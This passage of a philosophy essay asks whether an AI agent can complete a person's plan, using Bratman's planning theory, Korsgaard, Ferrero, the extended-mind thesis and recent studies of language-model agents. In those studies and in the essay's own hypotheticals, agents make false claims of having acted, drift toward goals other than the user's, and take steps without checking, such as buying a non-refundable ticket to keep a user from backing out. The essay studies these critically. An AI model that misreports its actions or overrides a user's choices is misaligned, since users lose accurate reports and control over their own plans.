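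Hedden's argument is also about belief, and he leaves rational action to other work. He considers replacing personal identity with a relation he takes from Parfit, psychological continuity with the right kind of cause. He objects that facts about this relation, like facts about identity, usually aren't evidence for anything relevant, and so can't affect what someone ought to believe. This is a strong objection for belief, but whose plan something is doesn't depend on evidence in that way. If plans belong to people partly through psychological connections across time, as Bratman holds, those connections can help make the plan Ana's even though they support no belief about Lisbon. Someone could therefore accept Hedden's whole argument about belief and still think that Ana in September has a relation to the plan that nobody else has. Others, such as Podgorski (2016), reject his view of belief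 too. Podgorski endorses an approach to rationality on which all the norms are norms over time, and focuses on processes of reasoning.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum think the time-slice picture of agency, on which each agent lasts only a moment, is mistaken. But they point out that on this picture an agent can be autonomous only through its relation to earlier agents. Acting autonomously means being guided by one's own judgements, and guidance takes time. Even someone who acts at once on a fresh decision is drawing on what was in their mind a moment before. This would help a defender of AI completers, because it would mean that one agent can be properly guided by another's judgements. But the AI agent's choice would have to be guided by Ana's standpoint as closely as a person's choice is guided by what she was thinking a moment earlier.

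Knowing who is responsible for the booking may not settle whether the same person completed the plan. *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that because a person can be responsible for an action without having performed it, people would be responsible for most or all of their past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds. If that is right, Ana may have to answer for the guesthouse in version B without having chosen it.

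### One life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a reply to Parfit, Korsgaard supposes that no deep fact makes her identical to the person who will occupy her body in the future. She argues that she still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent.

She begins with unity at a single moment. Surgeons have cut the nerves that connect the two halves of some patients' brains, and in experiments each half can then work without apparent awareness of the other. The halves still have to work together because they share one body, and if they sent contradictory signals to the limbs, neither would get anything done. People also deliberate as if something over and above their desires chooses between them, rather than just waiting to see which desire is strongest.

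The same reasoning applies over time. Careers, friendships and family life take years, so a succession of agents sharing one body could have them only by cooperating. Korsgaard thinks even this understates a person's unity over time, because it assumes a present self that already has its own reasons and then decides whether to cooperate with later selves. Someone who acts as the person carrying out a particular plan of life already identifies with her future. Korsgaard concludes that "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that people lead one life because they are one person.

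Her argument restores the unity that the time-slice view removes, but it changes the explanation in premise (1). On her account, Ana is the same agent partly because she goes on with plans like this one, and no prior fact about sameness makes her September choices part of the plan.

This kind of unity can extend beyond a single human being. Korsgaard compares a person to a state. Citizens form a state by adopting ways to resolve conflicts, make decisions and plan together, and by treating certain people's decisions as the decisions of the whole. She writes that agents come in different sizes, and that two people who can communicate may become a single agent for a given activity. She regards the human body as the basic unit of action only "given the technology we have now". She was thinking of technology that could copy people into new bodies, but nothing in her argument obviously prevents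 Ana and an AI agent from being one agent for booking trips.

Ana and the agent would need a way of settling conflicts that counts as the pair's own, something like the citizens' constitution. In version B they hardly have one, since Ana gives instructions and the agent acts on them. Ana also made the plan alone in March, so a pair formed in September would be taking over her plan, as a firm does when a shopkeeper brings in a partner. The pair was supposed to settle whether the plan is still hers, but the takeover raises that same question.

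Korsgaard also thinks it matters who starts a change. Someone whose character changes because of wholly external interference may lose the continuity that matters to her identity. Someone who takes medication to overcome her cowardice, because she really wants to be brave, can keep it even if she becomes very different. Ana's use of the agent may be like taking the medication, since she starts the process herself. But the person who takes the medication knows what she wants from it, while Ana has decided only that her lodging should be affordable. She clearly chose to let the agent decide the rest, but she didn't decide it herself.

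### Taking up an earlier plan

Ferrero also denies that a later self inherits a plan just by being the same person, and he describes in more detail what she has to do. People can think and act directly only in the present. In March, Ana can't form September's intentions the way she can decide to stand up. She can only leave plans, memories and tickets that will affect what she does in September. Ferrero calls the place where a person has this direct control a *temporal self*. Unlike the instantaneous slices that metaphysicians discuss, temporal selves last a little while, overlap with their neighbours and belong to an agent who lives for years.

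Since each temporal self controls only its own short stretch of time, a person can become alienated from what she stood for earlier. In September, Ana might look at her plan and find that it means nothing to her. Telling her that it is her plan won't help. If this means she is continuous with the woman who made it, she can agree and reply that she has changed completely since then. If it means she still shares that woman's practical standpoint, it assumes what she is denying.

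Ferrero concludes that Ana becomes one integrated agent with her March self by taking up the standpoint they share. He calls this *temporal identification*. He compares making a plan to issuing an invitation. When a later self accepts it, the same agent extends to the new moment. People usually accept automatically and notice it only in unusual situations, such as an identity crisis. Someone who has always lived from day to day might also have to think about whether to accept when asked to save for a retirement decades away. Ferrero thinks such a person could reasonably treat her future self as a separate party.

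Ferrero contrasts the invitation with a weaker one to cooperate. Separate selves can accept the weaker invitation and work towards a shared goal as a "we" while keeping separate standpoints. He doesn't consider whether an AI agent could accept the stronger invitation, but an agent that finishes Ana's plan because she asked it to seems to have accepted only the weaker one.

The difference affects which decisions need justifying. According to Ferrero, an integrated agent can accept a loss at one time for a benefit at another, but imposing such a trade across separate agents normally requires special justification. Suppose the cheapest flight leaves at six in the morning. If Ana books it, she gives up sleep to save money and needs nobody's permission. If the AI agent books it, it makes the same trade for her, and even a very good trade can need her permission. This is a better reason to deny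 the agent Ana's standing than the mere fact that it isn't Ana.

It also suggests a better version of premise (1). A later self's refinements need no further warrant when she carries on the same intention from a standpoint she shares with her earlier self. Ana normally does this without noticing, the Russian with the marshes doesn't do it, and the duplicate from the teletransporter arguably does. The amended premise doesn't mention personal identity, so it leaves open whether an AI agent could meet the condition.

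### Whether the AI agent could be part of Ana

One can also dispute premise (2). In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook that he takes everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the role in his life that memory plays in Inga's.

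If Otto's notebook can be part of him, an AI agent that Ana has used for years might be part of her. In version B, she would then have completed her own plan. This would defeat premise (2), but it would not show that a stand-in can fill the later self's role, because the agent would be part of Ana and not a stand-in.

Clark and Chalmers gave four features that make the notebook count as part of Otto's memory. Otto relies on it constantly, can consult it easily, accepts what he finds there automatically, and wrote the information down because he endorsed it at the time. They were unsure whether the earlier endorsement was essential. Ana may rely on her agent constantly, consult it easily and accept what it tells her without checking. But she never endorsed the guesthouse, because the agent found it in September. On this view, the agent's record of her stated preferences is arguably part of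 her memory, but its choice of guesthouse is new information to her.

A supporter of the extended-mind reply can answer that every decision is new when someone makes it. If Ana had chosen the guesthouse with her own brain, she wouldn't have endorsed it earlier either. That seems right, so the newness of the choice can't exclude the agent. Whether the agent is excluded depends on whether the process that produced the choice was Ana's.

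Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, examine a closely related question about devices that use machine learning. Following earlier writers, they call a device an AI-extender if it performs substantial cognitive tasks as part of its user's own cognitive processes. One example is a navigation app that a taxi driver always uses and doesn't question while everything seems to be going well. She is very good at finding her way around the city with the app, and would be almost helpless without it. The driver and the app form one extended agent, written A[E], rather than a collective of two agents, A+E. The extended agent is autonomous but the extender isn't, and they contrast extenders with autonomous AI systems such as delivery robots.

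Ana's agent seems more like the robot. She gives it a goal, and it works out the steps and keeps working while she is asleep. If the guesthouse is full, it looks for another, which neither a notebook nor a standing order at the bank can do.

Making choices isn't enough to exclude an AI agent, however, because a navigation app makes choices too when it picks the route. A plausible difference is that the driver watches the road and turns the wheel at every junction, so the app's choices become actions only through her. A travel planner that brought each choice to Ana as it came up would be similar to the app, but an agent that books the whole week overnight acts on its choices without her.

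Clark and Chalmers extended their claim from notebooks to people. They thought that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a secretary or an accountant might do so too. If they are right, an autonomous agent can hold part of another person's mind. But an accountant who remembers a client's beliefs about her finances doesn't thereby make the client's decisions.

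Telakivi and colleagues similarly distinguish being part of someone's thinking from being part of the agent who acts. Two of their imagined cases illustrate the difference. Riku has difficulty recognising other people's emotions and wears a helmet that detects them in faces and voices. He has always wanted to respond to people's feelings, and the helmet lets him do so. Reko is struggling to keep up with his work and family, so he uses a planning assistant that schedules his tasks, suggests replies to messages and sometimes advises him to drop something. This goes well at first, but after a while he feels that he is no longer in charge, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he no longer has full control of his choices.

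They find it natural to count Riku's helmet as part of the agent and to see Reko's assistant as something outside him that gets in his way, even if the two devices play matching roles in their users' thinking. They suggest starting with the capacities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever supplies those capacities as part of the agent. This works well for their question about moral responsibility but less well for Ana's, because it makes the boundary depend on whether the device helps. An assistant that worked in exactly the same way in two people's lives could count as part of one person and as outside interference for the other. Reko has lost the final say over his own day, and we can ask whether Ana still has the final say over hers without first deciding how helpful her agent is.

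Disagreements offer another test. Hedden (2019), in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, notes that it is irrational for one agent to believe something and also believe its opposite, but not for two agents to disagree. Suppose Ana has heard that the conference will start a day late, but the AI agent hasn't and books a flight for the original date. If the two were one agent, it would have contradictory beliefs. It is more natural to say that Ana forgot to tell the AI agent. The test isn't decisive, because Hedden discusses cases in which it is unclear whether there is one agent or several, and proposes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. Someone who agrees with him could accept that Ana, the AI agent and the two together are three agents. But then the pair's completing the plan wouldn't show that Ana completed it.

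Even if the AI agent were part of Ana, its choices might not have the authority to speak for her. Her craving for a rooftop pool is also part of her, and it lacks that authority. The agent's choice of guesthouse would have to belong with her plans and policies, that is, to carry on her March intention from her own standpoint. Ana's September self has to meet the same condition.

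## Whether AI agents hold plans of the kind Bratman describes

To carry on Ana's intention, an AI agent would need states that function as intentions do. It would have to keep a plan for weeks, use it to decide which options are worth considering, and act on it when the time comes. It could do this without being conscious or being Ana. Engineers could in principle build a program that works this way, and in 1988 Bratman helped design one.

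### One open question in the 1988 design

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, by Bratman, Israel and Pollack, applies to robots Bratman's point that deliberation takes time. Planning programs of the period typically worked out a plan on the assumption that nothing would change in the meantime. Decision theory described an agent that calculates the expected value of every available action and picks the best. If a robot worked either way, its circumstances would often change before it finished. In the paper's design, the robot's existing plans limit how much thinking it has to do.

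The robot has separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions, and its intentions are organised into plans. It also has a *plan library* of recipes, which record which actions bring about which results. Bratman and colleagues use the word "plan" only for what the robot has adopted, so it can have a recipe for booking a room in Lisbon without having a plan to book one.

Suppose an AI agent built this way takes over Ana's trip in September. The lodging is still open, and the agent has already set aside two evenings for her brother. To fill the gap, the *means-end reasoner* proposes the conference hotel, a guesthouse in the old town, and a flat to rent by the week. It can run at any time, but it has to run once the plan is about to become incoherent, for example when the last affordable rooms are being booked. A separate component, the *opportunity analyser*, proposes options in response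 to changes in the world. Here it proposes a free room, offered by email to anyone who will help at the conference every evening.

All four options go to the *compatibility filter*, the design's version of Bratman's filter of admissibility. It rejects the conference hotel, which would break the budget, and the free room, which would take up both of Ana's evenings with her brother. The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than full deliberation, so it might check only prices and overlapping times. A filter that crude makes mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through a flat whose owner hands over the keys only before Ana's flight lands, or "clogged" and block a hotel that looks too expensive because its price includes a returnable deposit.

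The *filter override mechanism* runs alongside the filter. It holds the conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway and reopens the plan that conflicts with it. If one condition is a saving of more than 400 euros, the agent has to weigh the free room against the two evenings, though it may still keep the evenings. If nothing triggers the override, the agent compares only the guesthouse and the flat in *deliberation*. If it chooses the guesthouse, the intention to stay there joins the plan and helps filter later options, such as a dinner that ends after the last bus to the old town.

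Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious if it reconsiders its plan when an incompatible option comes up, and bold if it carries on. Their example is Rosie, a robot on its way to replace the screen of a faulty terminal. If the only fault is the contrast setting, reconsidering is worthwhile, because adjusting it takes almost no effort. If Rosie finds that the old screen can be repaired, working out whether to repair or replace it may take more time than the better choice is worth. No rule for when to reconsider gets every case right, and a robot that wastes less time reconsidering will also miss more changes worth making.

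They leave the override to the robot's designer, though they suggest that a robot might eventually adjust its own. Who sets it matters a lot to Ana. Suppose the firm that sells the AI agent sets the threshold at 400 euros, and Ana wouldn't give up an evening with her brother for 4,000. The agent then has every part of the design and still reopens a question she regards as closed. Her own threshold for reconsidering is close to the policies about how much weight to give different considerations that, for Bratman, help to make up her standpoint. An agent completing her plan would need to know that threshold as well as the plan.

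### Handing part of a plan to another agent

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) sets out the beliefs and intentions that several agents, human or artificial, need to carry out a plan together. The theory, SharedPlans, is a specification in formal logic for people who design such agents. Grosz and Kraus don't claim that it fully describes how humans collaborate.

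In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. Kate *intends to* make the appetiser. Agents can intend to do only their own actions, and only those they believe they can do, and the intention commits them to working out how. Kate also *intends that* Dan be able to make the lasagne. This rules out conflicting plans, such as using the only suitable pan all afternoon, and may lead her to help him, but it doesn't commit her to working out how to make the lasagne.

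Kate has settled on mushroom puffs but hasn't chosen a recipe, so her plan is partial. In Grosz and Kraus's formal definition, an agent that intends a complex action and has only a partial plan for it also intends to elaborate that plan. Snedegar argued for a similar norm, that people should fill in their partial plans.

Grosz and Kraus also let agents contract out steps of a plan. Kate's plan for servicing her car might include paying someone else to change the oil. Grosz and Kraus represent a plan's steps as a tree, with the main action at the top and smaller steps branching below it. When Kate contracts out the oil change, a branch for getting someone else to do it replaces the branch with the steps for changing the oil.

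Under this model, Ana in version B intends to get the agent to arrange her lodging, and intends that she have somewhere to sleep. She can't intend to choose the guesthouse, because the agent chooses it. Her tree contains a branch for instructing the agent and giving it her card details, and the guesthouse appears only in the agent's tree. Grosz and Kraus's model fits the suggestion that the trip is Ana's plan down to a certain level and the agent's below it, though they weren't asking whose plan it was.

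In the late 1990s the researchers Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone drew a distinction that helps to locate that level. In *closed delegation*, the person handing over a task also specifies the steps, as Ana would if she told the agent to book a particular room for six nights from a particular date. In *open delegation*, the person hands over a goal and the agent plans the steps. One request can mix the two, for example by fixing the flight and leaving the lodging open.

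In closed delegation, the agent only has to follow the refinements Ana has already made, while in open delegation it has to make a plan and then keep to it. Researchers have recently tested language-model agents on both.

### Whether language-model agents keep to a plan

Many AI agents have no separate store of intentions like Rosie's. A language model writes text, a program around it carries out any action the text calls for, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The agent's plan, if it has one, is usually a passage in that text. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) survey machine learning in designs that descend from the 1988 one and repeat other researchers' warning that agent builders increasingly treat explicit beliefs and intentions as unnecessary.

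*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that engineers treat an agent's queue of planned actions as its intentions. The agent works through the queue unless a trigger, such as new evidence or too much risk, makes it reconsider. This is close to the filter override, but it is a design recommendation and doesn't show how existing agents behave.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on plans that someone else supplies. It analyses 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair faults in real software. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code, and check the patch. Nothing enforces the plan. Liu and colleagues ran four models under eight conditions, which included removing the plan, reordering it,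 adding phases, and repeating it every five steps.

Each run received three scores, for the share of planned phases that appeared, the share that appeared in the right order, and how far the run stayed within the planned phases. The overall score is the cube root of their product. A run that finds the code, patches it and stops includes half the planned phases in the right order and adds no others, so it scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or about 0.63 overall.

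Devstral-small went through the plan's phases in order but added work outside the plan, while DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped or reordered phases. Compliance was generally higher in runs that fixed the fault, and it fell by 13% on average on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results, which fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. An intention that has to be restated this often is weak, even though people write themselves reminders too.

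Without a plan, the agents fell back on workflows learned in training. They did worse with a poor plan than with none, and even sensible extra phases could make results worse when they didn't fit the workflow a model had learned. If the same holds for travel, a model might fill the gaps in Ana's plan with its learned routine for booking trips, with little influence from her.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied plans that agents write for themselves. They tested three models on web browsing, software repair, and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and then worked step by step, with nothing forcing it to follow the plan. A run counted as following the plan only if the model carried out every checkable step in the declared order, though it could take other actions in between.

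On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives 22% as the low end of that range, but its table lists Gemma-4-26B at 12.1% on software repair. On the fourth benchmark, which tests web browsing, agents kept the plan in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents kept longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept plans of four or five steps in roughly 37% to 50% of runs, plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%, and longer ones almost never.

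These figures need some caution. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs by hand, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the automatic checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The measure also can't distinguish an agent that loses track of its plan, which violates Bratman's norm of stability, from one that finds a cupboard empty and sensibly changes course, which is consistent with the norm.

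In another condition, the model chose a type of plan and a separate program made the agent carry it out in that form. The AI agent is the whole system, so it did have a plan that controlled its conduct, even though the language model alone didn't supply the control. With DeepSeek-V4, success in ALFWorld rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 92% with the best of these programs, which had more attempts because it tried several plans and kept the most promising result. A program that followed one fixed plan reached 56%, and one that revised the remaining steps as it went reached 63%. On one web benchmark, though, the fixed plan worked best for Gemma. Enforcement gives an agent stability, but the agent still needs something like Rosie's override to know when to change its plan.

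### Goals that turn out to be impossible

Cohen and Levesque, two computer scientists who formalised commitment soon after the 1988 paper, held that a rational agent drops an intention once it believes the goal is unachievable. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do this, along with other planning skills. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as placing hospital patients in suitable beds, and gave each a hidden formal model that determines which actions are possible and whether any plan can succeed. Ten tasks had no solution. The 1,800 test runs covered four models with various prompts and agent designs.

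The best combination solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when a system had to write out a complete plan in advance. The best result was 40% when agents acted step by step and any impossible action ended the run. Acting step by step shouldn't have been harder, since an agent could have read the description, made the whole plan and then carried it out. Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a fresh check of the current state.

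The systems recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs. Adding a critic, which reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it, didn't help. The critic could see only the same record as the agent and caught none of the unsolvable tasks.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these agents with the bold agents of earlier research, which carry out their plans without reconsidering them. The comparison is only partly right, because a bold agent in the 1988 sense already has a plan, whereas these agents often committed to an action before their plan was complete. The researchers deliberately chose GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and smaller versions of each, which were old models by late 2026, because the prompting methods under test were designed for models without built-in extended reasoning. The percentages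 are therefore weak evidence about the newest agents, but the test is worth repeating on them. If no room in Lisbon fits Ana's budget, her later self would notice and change the trip, and an agent completing her plan should at least tell her.

### Holding a goal over a long task

An agent can also keep working but gradually shift to a different goal. *Technical Report* (2025) tested for this "goal drift" by running agents over more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. All of the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the environment pushed them towards competing goals.

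Newer models resist this pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put recent agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund and told them to maximise profit. They kept to that goal well under pressure. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift.

This could matter whenever one agent hands a plan to another. Suppose a cheap model starts planning Ana's trip in June and shifts from keeping within her budget to collecting hotel loyalty points. If a better model takes over in September and works from the June record, it may go on collecting points, and so continue the first model's plan rather than Ana's. Ana might also misremember her plan by September, but she can check it against her own reasons for the trip.

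### Treating a stated plan as a commitment

In March, Ana might ask the agent to watch prices and book in September. If it agrees, something has to make it act in September. A person's intention normally lasts until then, but many chatbots run only when a user writes to them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use the term *empty commitment* for a promise of later action that nothing in the system can carry out. They distinguish it from a *false action claim*, where the system says it set a reminder but didn't, and from an *unanchored* promise, where the system has a suitable tool but doesn't use it.

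They sent 293 requests, such as reminders and follow-ups, to four small models in several configurations. Small models with no tools and no information about when they would run failed in one of these three ways in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model tested separately, failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mostly because it declined to promise or asked a question first. It also judged the responses, including its own, so that figure deserves some caution. Telling the small models that they couldn't act between messages nearly halved their failures when they had no way to carry out the request, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Every model still made some promises without the necessary tool call.

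Tang and colleagues treat a commitment as something one party owes another. For Bratman, an intention commits the person who has it, whether or not anyone else knows about it. An agent can have one kind of commitment without the other. It can promise Ana a September booking without any intention that would lead it to keep the promise, or it can hold firmly to a plan that she has never seen.

A plan that an agent writes at the start of a task is therefore weak evidence of commitment in Bratman's sense. It is closer to an entry in Rosie's plan library until something makes it control later steps. A scheduled job can make the plan control when the agent acts, and an enforcing program can make it control the order of the steps. If the agent tells Ana that it will book the guesthouse on the hill, she would be unwise to send her brother the address based on that message alone. Once a booking exists,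 she can rely on it even if the agent forgets the plan, because she is then relying on the guesthouse rather than the agent.

### The objection from reinforcement learning

This assumes that Bratman is right about what plans are. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, disputes his claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it moves a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The abstract draws on reinforcement learning, an approach in computer science and psychology in which agents learn the value of actions by comparing what happens with what they expected.

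In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, so it can simulate several steps ahead before acting. Suppose Ana's direct flight has a 90% chance of arriving in time for dinner with her brother, and a flight with a connection has a 60% chance. If arriving in time is worth 10 and arriving late is worth 2, the direct flight is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The connecting flight is worth 6.8, or 8.8 if the money it saves counts for another 2, so the direct flight is better. If the connecting flight's chance of arriving in time rises to 70%, it is worth 9.6 with the savings included, and the agent should choose it instead.

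People show this sensitivity in experiments. When their first choice affects which options they will probably face next, that choice reflects both the probabilities and the value of those options. The abstract concludes that planning *is* the simulation of outcomes from future decisions. If so, deliberation happens during planning, and an intention can't end it before planning begins. Ends and means are also chosen together, because the planner weighs the value of dinner with Ana's brother only along with the ways of getting there.

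Bratman could reply that he never held that an intention ends all deliberation. In his theory, Ana still has to deliberate about flights after settling on Lisbon, and she could do so by simulation. The 1988 design uses plans to limit what an agent simulates, because a real agent can't simulate everything. Choices in an experiment that offers a few options are also weak evidence of how someone keeps an intention from March to October. The abstract allows for grouping small actions into larger units, which reduces the work, but a unit such as "reach for the cup" covers far less than a trip planned seven months ahead.

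Reinforcement learning need not exclude commitment, either. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) models agents as choosing actions in a world of states and probabilities, and scores how strongly they intend a goal with an "intention quotient". An agent counts as committed if its score stays high from some point on and drops substantially only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can't reach it. This definition is based on conduct and leaves out the states of mind that most philosophers of intention discuss. By this measure, an agent could be committed to Lisbon without having a separate state of mind that settled the question.

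If the critics are right about planning, a completer needs Ana's values and a good model of the world rather than what the 1988 design provides. It can treat her March plan as evidence about those values, and it would also have to account for what she has already done, such as buying a ticket she can't return. It might then calculate that she would be happier in Porto in November. It would have planned well by its own standards, but Ana asked for help with a week in Lisbon and could fairly complain that it had replaced her plan. To avoid this, the completer would have to give some value to keeping to what she had already settled. Bratman's suggestion that people care about governing their own lives over time could supply that value, but the completer would still have to find out how much Ana cares about it.

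## Acting together with oneself over time, compared with acting through an AI agent

Bratman's second argument for the plan-theoretic model bears more directly on AI agents than his argument from what plans are for. In *Acting over time, acting together*, Bratman (2014) conjectured that the capacity to plan underlies both one person's action over time and several people's action together. If the connections between a person's morning and evening selves resemble those between two people painting a house together, then similar connections can hold between separate agents, and an AI agent might come to have them with its principal.

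### What it takes for two people to act together

Mara and Jon mean to paint their house together. On Bratman's account they share an intention to paint it when five conditions hold:

Each person intends that they paint the house and that this happen partly through the other's intention that they paint it, so their intentions interlock.

(B) Each intends that they do it by responding to one another as they work, and so through relevant sub-plans that mesh.

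(C) Each believes, correctly, that the two intentions depend on each other to persist.

(D) Each believes that if both intentions persist, they will paint the house.

(E) All of this is out in the open between them.

The second half of (A) excludes some sinister ways of doing things "together". In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman imagines two people who each intend that they both travel to Boston, but who each plan to achieve this by throwing the other into the boot of a car. The requirement that sub-plans mesh excludes a subtler case, from Bratman's *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008). A traveller wants a companion to go to New York willingly, but plans to trick her onto the train when she means to drive. Their intentions interlock, but he is trying to bypass her sub-plan.

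Accidental mesh doesn't satisfy (B) either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry, people who would do nothing about a conflict between their plans lack a cooperative attitude, even if no conflict arises. If Mara and Jon both buy green paint, but neither would have given way had the other bought purple, their plans mesh only by luck. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a review of Bratman's 2014 book on the subject, reports that he once listed mesh as a separate requirement and later derived it from responsiveness.

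The dependence in (C) can have various sources. In the Boston example, the trip may be no fun alone, the travellers may need each other's help to board the plane, or they may have exchanged promises. Bratman offers the whole set of conditions as sufficient for acting together, but not as necessary. He allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role.

### The same conditions within one person

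Bratman returns to the example of the evening interview to find the counterparts. In the morning, the candidate chooses a strategy and plans part of it. She fills in the rest as she answers questions in the interview.

She expects her morning intention to be updated by the evening, and she means for the updated intention to produce her answers. In the evening, she means to follow through on what she decided. So the two intentions interlock, as (A) requires, though she may never spell this out to herself.

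For (B), she intends in the morning for her evening self to carry out the strategy in a way that fits what she has already worked out, and in the evening she tries to do so. She also intends the parts she sketched and the parts she adds to be compatible. For example, if she planned to spend two minutes on her last job, she won't start a ten-minute story about it.

Condition (C) carries over only in part. Her morning intention depends on her expecting to keep it if the evening goes as foreseen. In the evening she may know that she would not have this intention if she had not formed it earlier, but Bratman claims this only for some cases. The other two conditions carry over more easily. She believes throughout that she will follow the strategy if her intention lasts, and she can normally know all these facts about herself.

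Bratman concludes that planned activity connects a person's earlier and later intentions in much the way that a shared intention connects two people. He takes this parallel to support the plan-theoretic model because it explains why these connections matter beyond tidiness, namely that they let a person act "together" with herself.

Bratman limits the comparison. Mara and Jon influence each other, but the evening candidate can't influence the morning one, although the morning candidate's expectations about the evening can affect what she does. "Together" is a metaphor, because a single agent acts at both times. Bratman also rejects Edward McClennen's more literal version, in which a person's earlier and later selves strike a fair bargain. By the time the evening self keeps or breaks the bargain, the morning self is no longer there to respond. The comparison also covers only days that go roughly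 as expected. If the interviewer cancels or asks about something else, the candidate may have no strategy left to fill in.

### Ana and the agent

Bratman's theory of acting together covers groups like duets, but not groups in which one person has authority over the others, such as an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. Ana is in charge of her agent, so if the two of them fail one of his conditions, they might still be acting together in a way his theory doesn't describe. The conditions are useful here because they divide the connection between a later self and an earlier one into parts, and we can look for each part in version B.

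We also need to distinguish what the agent does from what it intends. Bratman imagines a stranger who walks down Fifth Avenue beside two friends, at their pace, without bumping into them. The stranger expects all three to keep walking in step, but he doesn't intend it, and might even be looking for ways to slow them down. To intend it, he would have to look for ways to keep all three in step, let that goal guide what he does, and rule out options that conflict with it. These are dispositions, so to test for them we need situations in which an agent that has them would act differently from one that doesn't.

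In (A), Ana asks the agent to arrange the trip, and it does. If she hesitates in August because her brother hasn't replied, an agent that intends her to go by way of her own intention will leave the decision with her, perhaps by holding a room she can cancel. An agent that aims only at getting her to Lisbon could buy a non-refundable ticket to stop her backing out, which is a milder form of the coercion in the car boot case. It is also doubtful that Ana meets her side of the condition. The candidate meant her evening *intention* to produce the answers, whereas Ana wants good bookings and would probably be just as content if they came from a program with no intentions.

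The agent seems to do better on responsiveness. When Ana writes that her brother is away on Tuesday, the agent moves the dinner. When it reports that the old town is nearly full, she raises the budget. Each influences the other, which makes them more like Mara and Jon than like Ana in March and Ana in September. But to be acting together, they must respond in ways that serve the activity they share. Two soldiers trying to kill each other respond to one another very closely, but they aren't acting together. An agent that adjusted to Ana's messages only to keep her subscribed would also respond closely, but it wouldn't tell her to postpone when that was the honest reply.

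The interdependence between Ana's intention and the agent's is uneven. The agent's intention should depend on Ana's, so that the agent stops when she drops the trip. But if she tells her brother she has cancelled and forgets to tell the agent, a scheduled job may still book a room in September. Ana's intention hardly depends on the agent's. If the agent broke down, she would use another one or book the trip herself.

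As for expected success, agents readily say that a task is feasible, but the tests on unsolvable tasks show that some of them are poor at noticing when it isn't. Openness is only partial. Ana can read the agent's messages and perhaps a record of its steps, and the agent can read what she has sent it, but much of what Ana intends isn't written in any of these.

A promise from the agent does not fill these gaps. Bratman's *two faces of our idea of acting together* describes two people who agree aloud to walk to the bank while each secretly intends not to. Their agreement may create obligations, but they have no shared intention, because neither is disposed to go.

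### Yao's "functional illusion"

In *Acting with AI*, the paper on legal liability, Yiheng Yao denies that current systems meet such conditions. Drawing on a 1992 article by Bratman, Yao lists five: a shared "we-intention", interlocking sub-plans, mutual responsiveness, a commitment to persist for as long as the other does, and common knowledge. AI agents adjust to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of a conversation, but in Yao's view this behaviour only imitates some of the conditions. Yao calls the result a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The danger is that people believe they have a competent partner and stop checking its work.

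The paper uses the conditions to sort human-AI interaction into three categories. In *pure tool use*, the person controls every step, as with a search engine. In *collaborative planning*, either the person sets a goal and the AI agent works out the steps, or the AI system recommends a course of action and the person carries it out. In *autonomous drift*, the system changes its own goals or starts taking steps without checking with the user. Version B falls under the first kind of collaborative planning.

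Yao wants courts to use the record of the interaction to classify the step that did harm. They would check whether the person set an overall goal, whether a chain of sub-goals or actions connects the step to that goal, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by being irreversible. If Ana's agent booked a week in Porto for reasons unconnected with anything she asked for, that would be drift. If it booked a suite in Lisbon at four times her budget, that would still be collaborative planning, though badly done, like the sponsorship deal that an agent in one of Yao's examples struck for a man who wanted meetings at Davos.

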